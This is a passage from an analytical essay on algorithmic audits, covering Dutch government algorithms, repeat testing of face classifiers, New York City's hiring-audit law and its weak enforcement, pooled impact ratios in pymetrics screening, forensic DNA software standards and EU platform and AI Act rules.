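The agency can use an estimate of the damage to decide how much money to set aside, but it has to check individual files to find out whom to pay. The city's auditor identified 45 wrongly refused families, and about 225 more remain among the 1,500 refusals that nobody has checked. Of those files, 375 belong to seasonal workers' families, and about 120 of these were probably refused wrongly. The other 1,125 files contain about 105 wrong refusals. If caseworkers start with the seasonal workers, they could find just over half of the remaining wrongly refused families by checking a quarter of the files. They should then check the rest,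 because a family's claim does not depend on how common its problem is. The agency should also reopen these cases itself, since many families will have missed the appeal deadline without knowing they had grounds to appeal.

Acting on an audit's findings takes staff. According to NL Times' *Dutch gov't overambitious; Budgets for social problems often unused* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the tax authority was not equipped to compensate the victims of the benefits scandal. It was short of staff and had to work with complex rules and outdated computer systems. A mitigation plan should therefore include a budget for correcting old decisions as well as for new software.

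Decisions that combine a score with human judgement are harder to reopen. The Dutch probation services use an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year when advising judges and prosecutors. *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the Inspectorate of Justice and Security found that OxRec has never predicted reoffending accurately. To find out whether a wrong score affected a sentence, someone would have to read the file and compare the score with the other reasons given. Cases in which the score was too high should be reviewed first, because those people may have been treated more harshly as a result. Where the score was too low, a new decision could punish someone for the government's mistake.

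### Who may read the report

For public bodies, Aránguiz Villagrán starts from the principle that official documents should be open. An audit report may expose weaknesses, however, so the guide describes several levels of disclosure:

| Level | Who can see the results |
|---|---|
| Maximum confidentiality | Only the agency that uses the system |
| Medium confidentiality | Also higher-ranking agencies or evaluators |
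| Lower confidentiality | Also other public bodies that could improve their own processes |
| Minimum confidentiality | Also outsiders such as universities, think tanks and international institutions, under non-disclosure agreements |
| Wide disclosure | The public |

Information counts as sensitive if its release could harm beneficiaries, interrupt the system's operation or make the service less effective. Evidence of discrimination or bias against certain groups should never count as sensitive. Aránguiz Villagrán wants it made public so that the people affected can defend themselves.

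This exception is the best part of the scheme, because the general test is easy to abuse. An agency could argue that news of a high error rate would reduce public trust and make its service less effective. At the highest level of confidentiality, nobody outside could question the agency, so the audit would not produce accountability in Bovens's sense. Even at the minimum level, a university researcher might learn that the system wrongly refuses seasonal workers but be unable to tell them. It would be better if an audit office decided what to withhold and the published version gave the reason for each omission.

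The exception also works only if someone has looked for discrimination. In 2022, the Dutch government told parliament that the Netherlands Court of Audit could not say whether a police algorithm's selection criteria had been discriminatory, because there had been too few checks for bias. An agency that has not done such checks should have to say so publicly. Otherwise, it could avoid embarrassment by never doing any.

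Aránguiz Villagrán also wants the public to be able to respond to the authority directly, at least through an email address for complaints and suggestions. An email address may be enough for suggestions, but a family without money for food needs a formal appeal with a deadline for the answer.

### Delaying publication

The guide allows an agency to publish an audit after it has dealt with the risks and repaired the weaknesses. Delay makes sense if readers could exploit a fault. For example, if the city's auditor had found a way for outsiders to download families' addresses and wages, publishing the method before the repair would have put every applicant at risk.

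But delaying publication can also harm people, because a family that does not know about the error cannot challenge its refusal. And if an agency is allowed to wait until the error is fixed, it can put off publication by putting off the repair. Security researchers commonly deal with this by giving a software company a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publishing whether or not the company has acted.

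Auditors could also use a fixed delay, but only for details that would help an attacker. In the city's case, they should publish the error rates for seasonal workers at once, because these help the refused families and give nobody a way to cheat. They could withhold the download method until the fixed period ends, but they would need to immediately tell any families whose data had already leaked.

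### Named and unnamed companies

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) is one of the few attempts to measure the effect of a public audit. It retested the face classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, the three companies named in the earlier *Gender Shades* audit, and also tested those of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions of their classifiers within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini report that these companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did significantly worse overall than those three. Amazon's classifier was wrong for 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's was wrong for 6.60% and 22.50%.

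The results suggest that the named companies could have reduced these errors earlier, since they did so within months of the audit's publication. They are weaker evidence that being named caused the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell whether those two companies improved more slowly or started from a worse position. The comparison also includes only five companies, and there are ten ways to choose three from five. Even if naming had no effect, the three named companies would come out ahead of the other two one time in ten.

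The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect. They may have improved their products for everyone, or mainly for photographs like those in the first audit. An auditor who repeats a test should therefore add new cases of the same kind to the old ones.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

Government audits usually have a less direct effect. In 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit drew up basic requirements for government algorithms, which the government did not have. It then assessed nine algorithms in use, chosen by their impact on citizens and businesses, their risk and their field. Three met all the requirements.

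| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result and main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Pass |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to registration numbers | Pass |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Pass |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Fail: no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Searches for people in the register of foreign nationals | Fail: unclear division of responsibility with the supplier |
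| National Office for Identity Data | Helps judge passport photographs | Fail: could not verify the algorithm's judgements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for COVID-19 support | Fail: weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Assesses claims for housing benefit | Fail: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Fail: weak IT controls |

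Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Most of these problems concern how an organisation manages its algorithm, so a pass does not show how often the decisions are right. The Court explains in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2023), a list of questions and answers, that it chose the algorithms by risk and that they are not representative, so the results do not show that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail.

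The state secretary for digitisation responded at once to the Netherlands Court of Audit's findings and promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The police and the migration service were less willing. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called their response particularly worrying and wanted the responsible minister to make them deal with the risks. The justice minister then asked the police to keep better records of their checks for bias, and a police working group took up the recommendations.

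The police algorithm, the Crime Anticipation System, stayed in use for another three and a half years. It divided an area into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated the chance of a crime in each from recent incidents and the number of known suspects living nearby. Areas where the police record more crime can therefore get higher forecasts, which may bring more patrols and more recorded crime. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the police decided to phase it out from 1 December 2025 after one of their own regular evaluations. The Court's audit may have influenced that evaluation, but the entry does not mention the audit.

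The migration directorate's algorithm finds people in the register even if their names are spelled differently. More than two years after its first audit of the algorithm, the Netherlands Court of Audit was auditing it again. The *Brief van de Algemene Rekenkamer* (2024), the Court's letter to parliament, rates the remaining risk as high because the algorithm greatly affects people in a sensitive process. The Court had also found weak IT controls in another algorithm, used for border checks.

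The government made slow progress on the Court's broader recommendations. In January 2021, the Court had asked the government to turn its requirements into practical quality standards for all algorithms. A first version appeared in July 2023. According to a second *Brief van de Algemene Rekenkamer* (2024), the standards were still unfinished in September 2024, although agencies badly wanted clear guidelines.

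Many other systems had received little scrutiny. For its report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, including experimental ones and some no longer in use. The organisations had not weighed benefits against risks for more than half of these systems, and had entered only 5% in the public register. They also had an incentive to classify systems as low risk. Auditing nine algorithms can help to fix those nine, but other agencies will not necessarily look for the same problems in their own.

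### Systems that governments gave up

Some withdrawals came much faster. In August 2023, the Dutch police stopped using RTI-G, a tool for predicting who would become violent, after an investigation by the journalism platform Follow the Money. NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023) reports that the decision took effect immediately and that the police announced a quality review of all their algorithms. They had planned to re-evaluate RTI-G's validity but dropped the plan because they doubted the tool was useful enough. Those doubts probably made it easier to give up than the Crime Anticipation System, which the police still described as a source of important information.

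The Dutch government refused to open SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud, to a technical audit. In 2020, a court found that SyRI violated European privacy rules, and the government had to stop using it.

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model it had built to select welfare applications for closer investigation, after its own tests and a pilot in 2023. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the model in 2025. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training cases, which reduced the difference in tests on past data, and the city then piloted the model on real applications. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

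The Amsterdam pilot is a good argument for checking a repair on new cases. If the city had relied on past data, it could have introduced the corrected model believing it was fair. Stopping was also relatively easy because the model had not yet replaced the existing process.

A finding in one city may have little effect elsewhere. In December 2021, Rotterdam's local audit office warned that sex and place of residence might be influencing the city's risk scores for welfare fraud. A member of parliament asked the government about similar algorithms in other municipalities. According to the trade magazine Compact, the interior minister decided against a national investigation, partly because such investigations were the municipalities' responsibility.

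### What made the difference?

Four features appear repeatedly in the cases where something changed: a named target, publicity, an authority able to act and a second measurement. None of them was enough in every case.

A named organisation cannot assume that critics mean somebody else, and its customers or voters know whom to question. Yet there is no public record of any change after Eticas named Laura, while the manufacturer of the US health care algorithm worked on a correction even though the researchers had not named it. Publicity seems to have prompted the police to act quickly on RTI-G, but the Australian government continued Robodebt for about three years despite heavy public criticism.

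An authority that can stop a system probably matters more when the organisation using the system wants to keep it. The court in the SyRI case had that power, and Amsterdam's government could end its own project. The Netherlands Court of Audit had to rely on ministers and parliament to act, and the changes it asked for took years. No authority ordered companies to stop selling face classifiers, but they could lose customers, which may have served the same purpose. Public bodies that distribute benefits have no competitors, so publicity alone is likely to affect them less.

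A second measurement is useful even if it causes no improvement, because it shows whether the system improved. Without the repeat test by Raji and Buolamwini, the public would have had to rely on the companies' claims that their new versions were better. Organisations that expect another test may also take the first one more seriously, but there is no way to separate that effect from the others in these cases.

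These cases are too few and too different to establish that any of the four features causes change. Journalists and researchers are also more likely to write about an audit that led to a withdrawal than about one that an agency ignored, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often audits succeed. Organisations may also have had other reasons to act, such as a new supplier, a lack of money or doubts of their own.

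A government could get better evidence of the effects of audits by choosing at random which systems to audit first. According to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the Netherlands Court of Audit examines three algorithms a year as part of its annual review. If it drew them at random from a longer list of high-risk systems, it could later compare the audited systems with those still waiting. But auditing 30 systems at that rate would take ten years, so several audit offices would have to pool their results to get an answer sooner.

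## Do laws that require audits make anyone accountable?

An organisation that expects a bad result has little reason to commission an audit, but a law can force it to. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so its hiring law is the longest-running test of this approach. The law has achieved little so far. Few employers have published an audit, the city has seldom checked on the others, and employers may keep using a tool even if the audit reveals a large disparity.

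### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice.

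An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and works out the impact ratios. The employer posts a summary on its website.

Whether an audit law makes anyone accountable depends largely on which tools it covers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Suppose two employers rent the same ranking software. One gives the ranking 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and experience 20%. The other gives the ranking 40% and the interview 45%. Only the first needs an audit, although the software may treat both employers' applicants the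 same way.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation is one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If it is one tool, an employer could pay at most 365 × $1,500 = $547,500 a year.

The law also sets no limit on the disparity. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The drafters relied on publicity instead, expecting it to help applicants avoid biased employers and to expose those employers to action under other discrimination laws.

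### What outsiders could find

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They covered 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

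These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

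Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

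Selective publication is a plausible explanation, because a published low ratio can help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because the 386 ratios came from only 13 reports, about 30 per report, and a tool violates the rule if a single ratio is too low. The nine low ratios could therefore involve far more than 2% of the tools. The reports also left out a fifth of all ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups, because the groups were too small. The city's rules allow this for groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

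### The city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

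The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the auditors' independence, the data and methods, the quality of the audits and the way employers had posted them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

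The department took the names of those 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit. Even a thorough review would therefore have missed the larger problem, which was employers that had published no audit.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have investigated further. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right that the law allows this, the city is partly responsible for how little anyone knows about compliance.

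The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical advice and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The Comptroller had exposed weak enforcement but had no power to make the department pursue any employer.

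### Passing on average

Better enforcement would not fix a weakness in the calculation itself. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Software from one vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommends applicants who score 0.5 or more, and employers usually reject the rest unseen.

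Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, which clearly passes the 0.8 threshold. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The software disadvantaged Black applicants in about 10.6% of the positions they could test, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most favoured group for those positions, another 40,833 applications would have gone forward.

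Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. In an invented example, a vendor screens for ten positions, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The software recommends 60 people from each group for nine of the positions, but 60 from group A and only 30 from group B for the tenth. The impact ratio is 0.5 for the tenth job, but 570 / 600 = 0.95 for all ten together. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) that gaps can also cancel out, since a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and reject it for finance jobs.

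New York's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers for an audit, and the city's worked example seems to merge all positions. US employment guidelines instead call for checking each job separately for discrimination, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors do the same. Their study shows that the permitted method can give false assurance, but it did not identify a particular audit that did, because its data predate enforcement of the New York law.

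A disadvantage of testing by position is that each test involves fewer people. Most applicants had not stated their race, and only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for Black applicants. An auditor should therefore report the pooled ratio and the ratio for every position with enough data, and list the positions that could not be tested.

Even this improved audit would miss applicants who are rejected everywhere they apply. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Forty-two models were used for positions at more than one company, so a person rejected by one of these models at one company would be rejected by it again at another. Each employer's audit could be acceptable even if all the employers rejected the same people. Only someone with the vendor's records can see that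 pattern, but New York makes employers responsible for the audit, most of whom rent the software and have little access to the model.

A low ratio is a reason to ask whether the tool selects people who are good at the job and whether a less discriminatory one would work as well, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can investigate such questions, but a 2025 executive order has cast doubt on the part of discrimination law that deals with unequal effects. If federal enforcement weakens, the New York law loses one of the main bodies it relied on to act.

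### Audits that meet the standard but miss its purpose

Clearer rules for auditors may not fix this, because a published standard can be too easy to meet. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied a standard for probabilistic genotyping software, which American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA from crime scenes. A swab often contains a mixture of several people's DNA. The software estimates how probable the DNA data would be if a suspect had contributed to the mixture, and divides this by the probability if an unknown person had contributed instead. A result of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to its makers.

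Under the standard, ASB 018, a laboratory must do its own tests of the software before using it in casework. The main purpose is to find out which kinds of sample give reliable results. In two federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested.

Jin and colleagues compared the standard with five published audits of STRmix. All five could count as compliant, yet none used the errors it found to set limits on which samples the laboratory may analyse. The standard mentions "limitations" repeatedly but does not define them or require anyone to write them down.

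The audits also left out much of what happens in practice. An analyst has to enter the number of people who contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can change the software's result. In an audit by New York's medical examiner, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 mixtures of five people's DNA. But laboratories in Maryland and Palm Beach gave the software the true number in their audits, which nobody knows in a real case. The standard allowed this because it requires laboratories to measure accuracy and to evaluate user inputs in separate clauses, and doesn't require them to test how user inputs affect accuracy.

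The laboratories also did not state in advance how much error would be too much. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly indicated that up to 1.3% of non-contributors, or about one in 77, had contributed to a sample, and it missed up to 16% of actual contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The Colorado laboratory's report suggests that the software's developer carried out some or all of the audit, which would defeat the purpose of having the laboratory check the product.

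Three of the five audits were finished before the standard existed, so these laboratories could have claimed compliance without changing anything. Such a claim is useful in court. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the software's results.

The evidence is limited. The researchers found only five reports, although they would expect about 100 to exist. They also gave every ambiguous requirement its most lenient reading, so a strict inspector might have failed some of these audits. Two of the five researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. But anyone can see the gaps in the wording of the requirements, and a laboratory that wants an easy pass can use them.

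### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year. These audits cover systems that rank posts and target advertisements, rather than systems that decide who gets a job or benefit, but they show how large audit firms audit algorithms when the law requires it. *Beyond the Checkbox* compares the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which EY and KPMG prepared.

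The auditors tested the same duties in different ways. For example, platforms must let users change how the recommender system selects content for them. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG attempted the hardest test, which was to establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year. It could not get enough evidence and gave a negative conclusion, a worse result than the other platforms received.

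The auditors also chose their own definitions. The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Meta's two platforms, EY accepted the age users entered. For YouTube, EY reported that the company sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures. EU rules require the evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no thresholds. The platforms choose and pay their auditors.

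*Beyond the Checkbox* proposes adding tests with simulated users, which would examine a platform's behaviour instead of its paperwork. Automated accounts posing as users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, with the same interests, would use the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor would count the advertisements related to those interests. But under the proposed rule, the auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless they see significantly fewer of these advertisements than adults. With only a few accounts, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the auditor would also need to fix the number of accounts in advance.

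The Digital Services Act has one clear advantage over the New York law. Its audit reports go to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action against a platform.

### Rules that rely on self-assessment

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems than New York's law does, but mostly does not require an outside audit. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The requirements for these uses were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so as of December 2026 companies and agencies do not yet have to meet them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against reading the delay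 as a general pause on AI regulation.

When the duties do apply, most providers will assess themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, so their providers do not need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to check products. The main exception is biometric systems, which come under point 1. An internal check may be useful, but it is not independent of the developers, as an audit must be. It also takes place before the system reaches the market, so it can't count wrong decisions about real people.

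Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, also focuses on the period before launch. It relies on the questionnaire that officials complete about their own system, and it adds expert peer review for systems at the higher risk levels. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required yearly impact assessments rather than independent audits from companies that use high-risk systems. The legislature postponed the law's start the following year.

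### Audit washing and the question of purpose

Goodman and Trehu, the AI Now Institute and other critics warn of audit washing, the use of a weak or irrelevant audit to make a system look trustworthy. On this view, a bad audit can be worse than none because it stops people from asking further questions. A judge who hears that a DNA program meets the standard may not ask about mixtures of DNA from five people, and an employer with a favourable vendor report may never test the system on its own vacancies.

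The danger depends largely on how much of the audit outsiders can read. Wright and colleagues could question New York's audits because employers had published their ratios, and Jin and colleagues could find fault with the DNA audits because four laboratories had put five reports in a public repository. Neither group could have done this with only a one-line claim that a tool "passed".

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) raise a more basic objection, that an audit accepts the system's purpose as given. Under New York's law, for example, auditors measure whether a tool recommends groups at similar rates, but not whether it identifies good employees. Software that tossed a coin for each applicant would pass every year, because with enough applicants its impact ratios would be close to 1. The law does not require anyone to test whether a tool predicts performance at work, and Bommasani and colleagues had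 no data on whether the pymetrics games do.

Legislators could meet part of this objection by widening the scope of audits to require evidence that a tool does its job better than a simpler method. The rest is a question of values, which auditors are not qualified to settle. Even if the software works perfectly, a legislature or court has to decide, preferably before anyone buys the system, whether an employer should judge people by how they play games or a state should predict fraud among its poorest citizens.

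### Repairs, tried and untried

Most of the proposed repairs already exist somewhere in a partial form:

| Repair | Where a version exists | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | ASB 018; New York's fixed calculations | Vague wording allowed weak audits, and pooled figures can hide gaps in single jobs |
| Approved auditors | Notified bodies under the EU AI Act | Most high-risk systems will not need one |
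| Mandatory disclosure | New York; Digital Services Act | Few employers published, and platform reports omit confidential annexes |
| A part for affected people | Notices and complaints in New York | Applicants rarely find the notices, and most test complaints went astray |

Jin and colleagues suggest that a better standard would name who must do each task, set a minimum amount of testing and require the intermediate steps. Before it starts, a laboratory would have to state which samples it intends to analyse and what error rate it will accept. Error rates could differ between laboratories, but each would have to commit to a figure that its own tests could contradict. The researchers also want people other than the standard's users to help write it, such as defence lawyers, who have a strong interest in finding the gaps.

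If the state approved auditors, it could more easily exclude those who do poor work or are too close to their clients. But approval would not have helped much with the New York law's main problem, because an approved auditor can only examine the tools employers bring forward.

Disclosure would work better if saying nothing were a violation. New York could require every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement in a public register, with either an audit or a signed explanation of why its software is not covered. The department could then check a random sample of the explanations. This would place little burden on honest employers and remove most of the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues describe. Researchers also need access to vendors' records. pymetrics provided its data voluntarily and had no veto over the results, but Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings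 will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They point to the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to give researchers access.

None of these measures creates a consequence for a bad result. A law could require an inquiry when the impact ratio is low. The employer would then have to show that the tool predicts performance and that no fairer alternative would do. An automatic fine for ratios below 0.8 would be simpler, but it would give employers a strong reason to choose data that puts the ratio just above that threshold.

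People affected by these systems still have the weakest position. The New York law gives rejected applicants no right to sue, and they can ask for a human assessment but usually cannot insist on one. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a system in which city agencies report their own algorithms. The city must now create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability with a public complaints process. A test like the Comptroller's would be an easy way to check that process. Someone could call with a made-up complaint and see whether anyone answers.
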